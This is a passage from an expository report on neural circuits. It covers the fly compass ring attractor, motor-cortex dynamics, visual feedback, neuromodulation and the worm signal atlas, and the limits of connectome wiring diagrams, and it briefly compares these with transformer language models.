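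In 1995 Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, proposed a circuit that would behave this way. They imagined the cells arranged in a ring by preferred direction. Neighbours excite each other and distant cells inhibit each other, so the only stable state is a single cluster of active cells, whose position represents the animal's heading. Because the cluster can sit anywhere on the ring, the network is called a ring attractor.

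Two other sets of cells move the cluster, one for left turns and one for right. A right-turn cell fires only if it receives both input from the head-direction cell at its own position and a right-turn signal from the balance organs. When it fires, it excites the head-direction cells just to the right of the cluster. The cluster moves right for as long as the turn lasts, and moves faster when the turn is faster. Skaggs and colleagues warned that the ring was meant to make the model easier to explain and did not describe where the cells lie in the brain.

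In the fly, the cells do lie in a ring. Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), studied what are now called compass neurons, each of which has its dendrites in one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure. They fixed a fly's head in place and let the fly walk on a ball floating on air. A screen surrounded the fly, and the scene on it turned when the fly turned the ball. A fluorescent protein that brightens with calcium showed which neurons were active.

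A single bump of activity, about 80 degrees wide, travelled round the doughnut as the fly turned. There was still only one bump when the scene contained two identical stripes. In darkness the bump followed the fly's turns with growing error. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump held its position, sometimes for more than 30 seconds.

Those recordings did not show whether the compass neurons produce the bump or only display the output of another circuit. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create a second bump at a chosen place. As the new bump grew, the old one faded. When the light went off, the artificial bump settled to a natural size and stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. The gradual drift matters because in a circuit where cells simply compete and the strongest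 wins, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Vivek Jayaraman, who led the work, said in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) that this was the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor.

In 2017, two groups found the cells that move the bump. Compass neurons send their output to the bar-shaped protocerebral bridge, and these cells, called shift neurons, run back from the bridge to the ring. Shift neurons from the left half of the bridge connect to the ring slightly clockwise of the wedge where the signal started, and those from the right half connect slightly anticlockwise of it. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues reported in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) that the cells with bodies on the right side of the brain fired more during right turns and less during left turns, while the cells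 on the left did the reverse. During a right turn, the right-hand set is therefore more active and pulls the bump anticlockwise.

Green, Adachi and colleagues (2017), in *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, tested whether the bump needs the shift neurons to follow the fly's turns. They gave these neurons a heat-sensitive protein that blocks their output when the fly is warmed to 32 °C. With the output blocked, the bump no longer reliably followed the fly's turns in the dark, although it could still follow a visible bar. Stimulating shift neurons at one spot in the bridge moved the bump to the position predicted from the anatomy.

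At that point the connections were largely inferred from which neurons lay close together under a light microscope. Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, traced them synapse by synapse with an electron microscope. They found the loop from compass neurons to shift neurons and back. They also found synapses between compass neurons in the same wedge, which would help sustain the bump. The activity of a class of inhibitory cells, Δ7 neurons, peaked exactly opposite the bump. When they blocked the output of the compass neurons, the bump disappeared, and activity rose across the whole ring whenever the fly turned.

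The researchers could not identify those inhibitory cells from the wiring alone, because Δ7 neurons release glutamate, which in flies can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. They had to measure which receptor genes the compass neurons use. Unexpectedly, several cell types seemed to do the same job, and many neurons both sent and received signals within a single small region, forming tiny loops that no theory had predicted. The method could not detect electrical synapses, and the team identified only about 60% of the inputs in the two main structures. A later, complete map, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, shows the same pattern of connections all the way round the ring, along with extra neurons that may connect its ends.

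The fine-tuning problem remained, because the theory assumed very many neurons. With only a few, some headings should be more stable than others, so the bump should slide towards them when the fly stops and stay still during slow turns. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these faults in flies walking in darkness and did not find them in the best performers.

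They then showed mathematically how a small ring can avoid the faults. A network of N neurons has N − 3 strengths of local excitation at which every heading is equally stable. For six neurons these are 12, 4 and 2.4, in the units of their model. At these strengths, the bump involves the same number of active neurons wherever it sits. At values in between, that number changes as the bump moves, and the bump slides towards fixed headings. But a well-tuned small ring is sensitive to noise and to small errors in its weights. The flies' performance suggests that their circuit is closely tuned, and nobody has shown how it stays that way.

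The compass meets most of the standards for understanding set out at the start of this report. Researchers know what it computes, the steps involved, and which cells carry out each one, and they can move the bump where they like. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculates that the most efficient way to rotate a bump is to increase the drive ahead of it and reduce the drive behind it. The two sets of shift neurons provide much the same input. Whittington and Dorrell note that artificial recurrent networks trained to keep track of direction or position develop the same kind of attractor.

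But even here the account isn't complete. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* describes three versions of the network that all reproduce the compass neurons' activity but predict different activity in the inhibitory neurons. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the real wiring does not always track turns better than scrambled wiring.

### Movement and population activity

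The motor cortex sends commands towards the muscles, but neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about what its activity represents. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos found that many of its neurons each fire most when a monkey reaches in a particular direction, and that combining their preferred directions, weighted by firing rate, gives the direction of the reach. During a reach, however, a single neuron's firing rate may rise, fall and rise again in ways that match neither the direction nor the speed of the hand.

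In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues suggested looking at the recurrent equation instead. A network's connections can generate a pattern over time from nothing more than a starting state. Take two units, with activity measured relative to a baseline so that it can be negative. Each excites itself with weight 1, the first excites the second with weight 0.25, and the second inhibits the first with weight −0.25. The leak and the self-excitation cancel, leaving

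τ dr₁/dt = −0.25 r₂ and τ dr₂/dt = 0.25 r₁

If the pair starts at (10, 0), it moves to (0, 10), then to (−10, 0), and continues around a circle. With τ at 20 ms, one revolution takes about half a second. Together the two units could supply the rising and falling signals that muscles need, though neither unit represents a direction or a speed. A different starting point would produce a different movement.

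Churchland and colleagues treated the firing rates of all the neurons they recorded in monkeys as the coordinates of a single point, and tracked that point as the animals reached. In the plane where rotation was strongest, the point rotated in the same direction for nearly every reach, starting from its position while the monkey prepared to move.

This also suggested an answer to the older question of why the motor cortex can be active before a movement without causing it. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, a change from 10 and 10 spikes per second to 15 and 5 alters the state of the cortex but leaves the muscle's input at 20. Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2014 that much of the activity during preparation cancels out in roughly this way.

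Such analyses rely on reducing the data, usually with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation. In motor cortex, about ten combinations often account for most of what a hundred neurons do. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues showed in 2014 that these combinations also limit what an animal can quickly learn. They had monkeys move a cursor with their recorded brain activity, then changed how that activity controlled the cursor. The monkeys adapted within hours when their usual combinations still sufficed, but mostly did not when the task required unusual ones. Later work found that monkeys could learn some unusual combinations over several days.

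Low dimensionality can still mislead, because it may reflect the task rather than the brain, as when a monkey makes only eight kinds of reach. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex, and found that no small set of dimensions captured nearly all of the activity. Whittington and Dorrell point out another problem. Grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced locations, are different from place cells and do a different job, but plots of the two populations' main components look very similar as a rat explores a box. They acknowledge that other analyses would separate the two.

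Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that the method used to detect these rotations finds them whenever neurons reach peak activity in a consistent order, whatever produces that order. But in 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham had compared the monkey recordings with artificial data that matched them in smoothness and in their simpler correlations, and found more rotation in the real recordings.

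A plot can't settle whether the connections generate the pattern, so interventions are stronger evidence. Emily Oby and colleagues (2025) asked monkeys with a brain-controlled cursor to run their usual sequence of neural activity in reverse. The monkeys could not do it, even for a reward, as one would expect if the circuit's connections determine the order of its states. But the motor cortex also depends on input from other regions. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) silenced the thalamus, one of its main sources of input, while mice reached for food, and this disrupted both the cortical activity and the movement at every stage. An equation with a fixed starting point and no input term I therefore does not describe the mouse's motor cortex, whose pattern arises from loops that run through several regions.

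### Feedback in vision

Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual area, V1, and go on to areas that respond to more complex features. Most routes between visual areas also carry signals back, though textbook diagrams often show only the forward direction.

Cooling V1 in monkeys until it stops working leaves the next visual area, V2, almost unresponsive, whereas switching off feedback usually changes responses without abolishing them. In 1998 Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues cooled a higher area that responds to motion, and neurons in lower areas became worse at distinguishing a moving object from its background, chiefly when the object was hard to see. In 2018 Lauri Nurminen and colleagues used light to suppress the feedback fibres from V2 to V1 in marmosets. Neurons in V1 then responded more weakly to small images within their own patch of the visual field and more strongly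 to larger images that extended beyond it.

Feedback also seems to matter for recognising difficult images. Kohitij Kar and colleagues (2019) collected pictures that monkeys identified easily but artificial networks without loops got wrong. In the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, the information needed to identify these pictures appeared about 30 ms later than it did for easy ones. In 2021, Kar and James DiCarlo used a drug to inactivate part of the prefrontal cortex, and both the late responses and the monkeys' accuracy got worse. Harder images may need more time and feedback after the first sweep of activity through the visual areas, which may be enough for easy ones.

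Predictive coding is the most ambitious theory of what the feedback is for. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, a higher area holds an estimate r of what is in the scene and sends down a prediction Ur, where U is a set of weights. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its input x and sends only the error, e = x − Ur, back up, where it adjusts the estimate:

τ dr/dt = U e

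If each level holds a single number, the input is 10 and U = 2, the estimate starts at 0 and the error at 10. The estimate rises until it reaches 5, when the prediction is 2 × 5 = 10 and the error is zero. Neurons that signal errors should therefore respond strongly to unexpected input and fall quiet when the input is expected. Rao and Ballard's model, trained on photographs, developed units that responded less to long lines than to short ones, as many neurons in V1 do. In the model, this happens because a longer line is easier to predict from its surroundings.

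Experiments on mice appeared to find the error signals. Georg Keller and colleagues (2012) had mice run past a virtual scene that moved at their running speed, then briefly froze the scene. Some neurons in V1 responded strongly, and less so when the mouse merely watched a recording of the same halt. But Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem (2021) found strong responses to sudden stops in patterns whose movement had never been linked to the animal's running. These neurons tended to respond best to slow movement, so a stop may simply be a visual stimulus that drives them, and running may increase their responses in general.

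Results from primates are also hard to explain with the theory. Selina Solomon and colleagues (2021) showed macaques and people images in a fixed order that was occasionally broken, and found nearly identical responses to expected and unexpected images. A defender could answer that the viewers had no reason to predict the sequence because they had no use for it. In mice that did form expectations, Shohei Furutachi and colleagues (2024) found that an unexpected image boosted the responses of neurons that already preferred that image. This boost is a surprise signal, but it differs from Rao and Ballard's equation, which subtracts the prediction from the input.

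Nurminen's results in marmosets only partly fit predictive coding. If feedback carries predictions, losing it should raise responses, but responses rose for large images and fell for small ones. There is good evidence that expectations and the animal's own movements affect early visual areas, but much weaker evidence that feedback throughout the cortex carries predictions and that the upward path carries only errors.

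### Loops through the body and the world

Some feedback loops run outside the brain. When an animal turns, what it sees and feels changes, and this affects its next movement. In the dark, a walking fly's compass follows its turns, but Kim and colleagues found that a tethered flying fly's compass rarely does. They suspect this is because the tether holds the body still, so the halteres, small organs that sense rotation, don't get their usual signal. If so, the same kinds of neurons and connections can compute differently depending on feedback from the body.

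Seelig and Jayaraman also changed the loop directly by making the scene turn more or less than the fly did. The bump then mostly followed the scene rather than the fly's own estimate of its movement. Green and colleagues saw an effect in the other direction, from the bump to the fly's behavior. After they moved the bump by stimulating shift neurons, the fly occasionally turned at once in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position. They did not pursue the observation, but it is what one would expect if the fly was trying to hold a course and mistook the false heading for its real one.

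### Which loops artificial networks lack

The claim that brains have feedback and artificial networks do not is too broad, since it depends on the network and on the loop.

| System | Loops among its own units | Its output returns as input | Weights change during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered image classifier | No | No | No |
| Recurrent network | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Language model writing text | No, in most designs | Yes | Usually not |
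| Brain | Yes | Yes, through the body and the world | Yes |

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, activity passes from the first layer to the last, and no later layer can alter what an earlier layer has already computed, so a single pass contains no feedback. The program then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, so the running system does have a loop. A model that can use software or control a robot also has a loop through the world. The program usually stores some of the intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the network uses but does not revise when it processes later ones. A few language models also have recurrent layers, which carry a changing state from one token to the next.

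The missing loops do not greatly limit what a network can compute in principle, because a recurrent network that runs for three steps does the same arithmetic as a three-layer network that uses the same weights in every layer. But a network with loops can do the same computation with fewer neurons. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four units on all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs, including XOR-like problems. Most wirings could learn only a few of the functions. Those with loops of two or three units did much better, and were often the sparsest wirings that could solve a given problem. The networks ran for only three steps, and the inputs only set their starting state, so the result concerns what small circuits can do and is little evidence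 about perception or movement.

Loops inside a network also let it keep computing for as long as a problem requires, whereas a fixed stack of layers always takes the same number of steps. A language model partly gets around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers, but every round of that loop has to pass through a token of text. In the fly's compass, the whole state of the ring feeds back on itself continuously, and the bump of activity can drift while the fly is standing still.

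## Chemical signals that a wiring diagram does not show

In the recurrent equation, one neuron can affect another only through an entry in the table of weights. Real neurons also release chemicals that drift away from the synapse and act on cells those neurons are not connected to. A connectome, which maps the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, does not show this extrasynaptic signalling.

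### How the signals work

A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how neurons and synapses respond. The best known, dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, are all monoamines, a family of small molecules. Most of their receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell instead of directly opening a pore in the membrane. These reactions might close some potassium channels, so that the same input produces more spikes, or reduce the amount of transmitter that a synapse releases. A small number of cells send these signals to many others. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) found that 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release monoamines and 251 have a receptor for at least one. About 96% of the resulting links join neurons with no synapse or electrical junction between them.

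Neuropeptides, such as oxytocin, are short chains of amino acids. Neurons pack them into dense-core vesicles, which can release them outside synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, which act over seconds to hours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Many wiring diagrams also omit electrical junctions (gap junctions) because they are hard to see at the resolution used for large maps. These junctions tend to bring the voltages of the cells they join closer together. Current usually flows both ways, though some junctions pass it more easily in one direction.

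Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells, a group of non-neuronal cells in the nervous system. They take up used transmitter and excess potassium. They do not fire spikes, but they respond to nearby activity with rises in calcium that last for seconds. They can also release substances that affect synapses, and one astrocyte in a mouse may touch around 100,000 synapses.

| Signal | Source | Reach | Speed | Main effect |
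|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monoamines | A few neurons | Most of the worm; in large brains, wide areas supplied by branching axons | Usually seconds or longer | Excitability, synaptic strength, learning |
| Neuropeptides | Most neurons | Beyond the synapse, but few measurements of distance | Under a second to hours | Excitability; sometimes direct activation |
| Electrical junctions | Two touching neurons | The adjoining cell | Under a millisecond | The partner's voltage |
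| Astrocytes | The astrocyte itself | Nearby synapses | Seconds to minutes | Transmitter release, neurons' excitability |

### Changing a circuit without changing its weights

A neuromodulator that makes a neuron more responsive raises its gain, g, which is how much the firing rate rises for each unit of input. In the self-exciting unit of the previous section, the activity faded with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If the unit multiplies its input by g before sending it round the loop, the time constant becomes

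τ/(1 − g w)

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and w is 1.1. With a gain of 0.8, g w is 0.88 and the circuit's activity fades with a time constant of about 170 milliseconds. With a gain of 0.9, g w is 0.99 and the time constant is 2 seconds. One second after the input stops, almost all of the activity is gone at the lower gain, but 61% remains at the higher one. At a gain of 0.95, the activity grows. The weight is 1.1 in all three cases, so someone who knew only the weight could not tell whether the circuit's activity would fade quickly, last for seconds or grow.

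The product g w changes whenever the chemical does, and no one can determine it from the size of a synapse, so calling it the real weight would not make a wiring diagram sufficient.

### The worm signal atlas

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best animal for finding out how much a wiring diagram misses, because researchers have mapped both its chemical synapses and its electrical junctions. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated its neurons one at a time and watched which others responded. They modified worms so that every neuron carried a light-sensitive protein, a protein that brightens with calcium, and coloured labels that identified the cell. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while recording activity in the rest of the head.

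They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and combined the results. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Under strict statistical criteria, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second by some route. The other 94% cannot all be counted as unconnected, because many passed neither the test for a connection nor a separate test for the absence of one, and the team measured some pairs only once.

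Directly connected neurons were the most likely to respond to one another, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between neurons grew. But many directly connected pairs reliably failed to respond.

The researchers predicted the responses with a connectome-constrained model, a simulation that takes its connections from the wiring diagram. They used synapse counts as weights, estimated from gene activity whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, meaning the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response. Agreement improved but was still poor when they fitted the weights and signs to the measurements without allowing new connections.

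Two neurons can communicate in more than one way. The sensory neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide.

Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms lack a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents, so their signalling outside synapses by peptides and monoamines is defective. A smaller share of their neuron pairs was functionally connected than in normal worms, and their responses matched the wiring model better, though still poorly. This would be expected if signalling outside synapses caused some of the mismatch in normal worms.

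For example, stimulating the neuron RID activated three types of neuron that have no direct connection with it. The shortest wired routes to them depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four maps of the worm. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so they are candidates for purely extrasynaptic communication. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some responses came in under a second. Peptides can therefore activate a neuron much as an ordinary transmitter does, as well as slowly adjust a circuit.

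The researchers state several limits. The worms were awake but immobilised, and the genetic modifications made them sluggish. After the drug treatment that switched on the light-sensitive protein, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may differ too. Responses to the same stimulus varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign. The atlas records the combined effect of all routes between two neurons, and it cannot show how neurons respond to several inputs at once. The wiring model's assumptions could also be wrong, which would explain some of the mismatch, but the evidence for RID does not depend on that model.

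### Do most signals still follow the wires?

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where peptide signals could go. They started from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, and kept 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes in which the receptor responded to the peptide at low concentrations. They then linked two neurons if one makes a peptide, the other makes its receptor, and their fibres run in the same bundle.

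Even with that restriction, the map contains 34% of all possible links, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. Only about 5% of the peptide links run alongside a synapse. The worm dies without its pair of CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses but are closely connected to the rest of the nervous system in the peptide map. Some pairs of neurons share as many as 18 different peptide channels.

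These links are possible signalling routes, inferred from gene activity and tests outside the animal. A neuron may not release enough peptide to use a given link, which may be why the peptide map is so much denser than the atlas.

The strongest evidence that wiring matters comes from the laboratory that made the atlas. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that allows a weight only where the worm has a synapse, and learns the size and sign of each weight from recordings. In animals it had not learned from, the model predicted responses to stimulation with 92% of the accuracy that the responses' reproducibility allowed. These included responses in neurons with no direct connection to the stimulated cell, which signals in the model reached by passing through several neurons. Models with a scrambled wiring diagram did much worse, and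 allowing connections that the real diagram lacks did not improve the predictions.

Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, told The Transmitter in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires". His colleague Matthew Creamer added that extrasynaptic signals may still be very important for individual connections, and that differences between animals could hide some of their effect. The 92% is measured relative to how well responses repeat, so it does not mean the model explains 92% of what a worm's neurons do.

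The result supports only part of the sufficiency reading. It suggests that the wiring diagram shows which routes most signals take, but the researchers had to stimulate and record neurons to find the weights. As in Lynn's models of recorded activity, a fitted weight can also include effects other than that of the synapse. If a peptide and a synapse both act between the same two neurons, as with AFD and AIY, the model will fit one number to their combined effect.

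It is also hard to tell from the wiring which neurons work together. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, grouped the head neurons once by their wiring and once by their responses in the atlas. The wiring gave 20 groups and the responses gave 6, with little overlap except among the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Chemical signals need not be the cause of the mismatch, because signals that pass through several neurons would also make the wiring's groups less distinct in the responses.

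A model can also reproduce behaviour-related activity without explicitly including peptides or monoamines. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) simulates 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forward or backward. The equation for each neuron has one term for its own properties, one for electrical junctions and one for synapses. The model reproduced the irregular switching between directions. But Morrison and Young fitted the synaptic weights to recordings, and they supplied the input from 112 other neurons by playing back real activity, which would already include the effects of peptides and monoamines.

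### One crab circuit with several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, shows most directly how chemicals can change what a fixed circuit does. It produces a pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second and filters food, and a gastric mill rhythm, which repeats about every ten seconds and moves the teeth that chew it. Researchers have identified the neurons and mapped their connections, and the circuit keeps working in a dish.

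The fast rhythm may stop, however, without its usual modulators. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024) cut the nerves that bring modulatory signals to the ganglion, and the fast rhythm was absent in 7 of 19 preparations. When they added a single neuropeptide, Gly¹-SIFamide, the ganglion produced the chewing rhythm as well. Neurons of a type called LPG, which normally fire only with the fast rhythm, then fired with both. These neurons also made the fast rhythm speed up and slow down in step with chewing, and this stopped when the researchers killed them with light.

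Other modulators produce different versions of the two rhythms. Dopamine alters the neurons' ion currents, the strength of their synapses and the place on the axon where spikes begin, according to *Dopamine*, a review of the chemical's role in movement.

The response to a modulator depends in turn on the animal's state. In *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) applied the same dose of Gly¹-SIFamide to isolated ganglia in salt water or in crab blood. In salt water, the peptide only sometimes started the chewing rhythm. It worked more often in blood from unfed crabs, and more often still in blood from crabs that had eaten an hour earlier. The researchers found no Gly¹-SIFamide in the blood, so other hormones probably made the added peptide more effective. Judging how likely the rhythm is therefore requires knowing whether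 the crab has eaten, as well as the wiring and the dose.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

The crab circuit shows that one set of connections can produce several behaviours. Different parts, or different settings of the same parts, can also produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) explored this with a simplified model of the lobster's fast rhythm that had three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to take control of the receiving cell. In about 20% of the combinations, the neurons fired in the right order. They then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits (2.2%), every feature fell within the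 range seen in the real animals.

Those circuits had little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could take any of the tested strengths, and only the connection from the LP neuron to the PY neuron had to be weak, as it is in lobsters. Two circuits produced almost identical rhythms even though every conductance shown for them differed at least threefold. The simulations are also evidence against the view that wiring is sufficient to determine a circuit's activity, because circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different ion channels.

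Degeneracy makes averaging across animals risky. In the self-exciting unit, a gain of 0.9 with a weight of 1.1 gives a time constant of 2 seconds, and so does a gain of 0.45 with a weight of 2.2. Averaging one animal of each kind would give a gain of 0.675 and a weight of 1.65. Their product is about 1.11, so activity in the averaged circuit would double roughly every 120 milliseconds, whereas in both animals it decays.

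A simulation can show that a circuit could work with widely varying parameters, but not that real animals use all of that variety. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models in *Models wagging the dog* to question the conclusion that nature builds circuits this way. Prinz and colleagues had already pointed out that a real circuit must also work under many different modulators, which might rule out many of the solutions they had found.

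Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) reports that several modulators acting together made the fast rhythm more similar across crabs. In simulations, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) found that the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion currents (*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*). For this circuit, at least, a list of synaptic weights would leave out the ion currents, which matter more.

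### Astrocytes and behaviour

Neuroscientists long treated astrocytes mainly as support cells, and they still disagree about which substances astrocytes release in a living brain. In recent experiments, astrocytes played a more specific part in behaviour, often by relaying noradrenaline signals.

When a young zebrafish swims without getting anywhere, it eventually gives up for a while. Alex Chen, Misha Ahrens and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 how this happens. Noradrenaline first makes the fish try harder. It also causes astrocyte-like cells to release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells. The adenosine acts on hindbrain neurons to suppress swimming. The delay between the two effects gives the fish time to struggle before it stops.

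In the same issue, Thomas Papouin's group described a similar pathway in slices of mouse hippocampus. Noradrenaline weakened the synapses there, but removing one type of noradrenaline receptor from the astrocytes alone abolished the effect. The signal therefore passes through astrocytes, which a model of signalling between neurons would leave out.

Other work links astrocytes to memory. Jun Nagai's group reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a frightening experience made some astrocytes in mice produce more noradrenaline receptors over the following day. When the mice recalled the experience, these astrocytes responded strongly, and interfering with their signals changed how stable and precise the memory was. In 2026 Olena Bukalo, Andrew Holmes and colleagues found that disrupting calcium signals in astrocytes of the amygdala, a region important for fear, also disrupted how nearby neurons represented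 a threat.

Astrocytes keep neurons supplied and clear away their waste, so disabling them in these experiments might impair behaviour even if they do not normally carry information. This objection applies less to the hippocampal experiment, which removed a single receptor and left the cells alive. Astrocytes also respond over seconds, so they are better suited to setting the conditions for fast computation than to carrying it out.

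### Adding the chemicals to a model

Someone who thinks of the brain as a weighted network can reply that none of this rules out a simulation. A modeller can add each chemical as a slow variable, a quantity that changes more gradually than the neurons' activity. In the self-exciting unit, let c be the concentration of a modulator, and let the gain be

g = 0.8 + 0.1c

With no modulator, the gain is 0.8 and the memory lasts about 170 milliseconds, as before. With c at 1, the gain is 0.9 and the memory lasts 2 seconds. If c decays with a time constant of ten seconds, the memory's time constant falls to about 1 second after one second and about 250 milliseconds after ten. A computer can calculate this easily. OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026), a design proposal for a simulated worm, would add 31,479 peptide interactions in this way, as a slow layer on top of the synapses.

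Adding a slow chemical layer to the wiring diagram is a reasonable reply, but it means accepting that the diagram alone is not enough. The state of the network then includes chemical concentrations as well as activity, and someone has to measure how each chemical changes each cell. Some chemicals also won't fit in a slow layer, since some of the peptide signals in the atlas arrived within a second.

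Modellers also don't know how far and how fast most peptides travel. *Investigating spatiotemporal dynamics of neuropeptide diffusion in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 2026 conference talk from Princeton, describes a way to measure this. The researchers make worm neurons release oxytocin, which worms do not normally have, and track it with a sensor that lights up when oxytocin binds to it.

Results from the worm may not apply to larger brains. Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by diffusion may suit the worm because it is small, and that distance could limit the speed, strength or reach of peptides in mammals. The neurons in a worm's head are within a few tenths of a millimetre of each other, while a mouse's cortex is about a millimetre thick and several millimetres across. A peptide that could reach most of the worm's head might affect only a small part of the mouse's cortex. Noradrenaline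 and the other monoamines depend less on long-distance diffusion, because the axons that release them branch through much of the brain.

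## What complete wiring diagrams have made predictable

A wiring diagram omits most of the chemical signals described in the previous section, but it might still be enough to predict much of what a brain does. Researchers can now test this in the fruit fly, which walks, flies and learns, because they have complete maps of its brain.

### Which maps exist

Researchers have about ten complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans*, covering both sexes and several stages of development, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They have also mapped a fruit-fly larva, with 3,013 neurons and 111,243 connections. The map of the adult female fly that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024 covers 139,255 neurons but stops at the neck. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told The Transmitter that such maps were "kind of a brain in a vat" (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior,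 new embodied connectome reveals*). In June 2026 Wilson and colleagues published a map that joins a female fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord.

In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, called it the largest brain map to date. About 95% of the cells in the fly's brain are common to both sexes.

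Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. As of late 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people had checked the tracing of only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest human piece was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

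### How researchers make the maps, and what is missing

To make a map, technicians preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin layers and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from layer to layer, and people correct its mistakes. For the male fly, technicians cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. Seven microscopes ran for a year, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, published by UKRI, the British public research funder.

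Better software has made wiring diagrams much cheaper to produce. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 50 to 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost 5 to 7 billion dollars, and probably more, because mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of one mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

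Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells and where they touch, but very little about which molecules are present. FlyWire, the project behind the female fly map, used software that classifies synapses by their appearance to assign a main transmitter to most neurons. But the images don't show which receptors are on the receiving side of a synapse or which ion channels a neuron has, so they don't show how easily the neuron fires. Each map also shows only one animal, as it was when it died.

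### Simulating a fly's brain from its wiring

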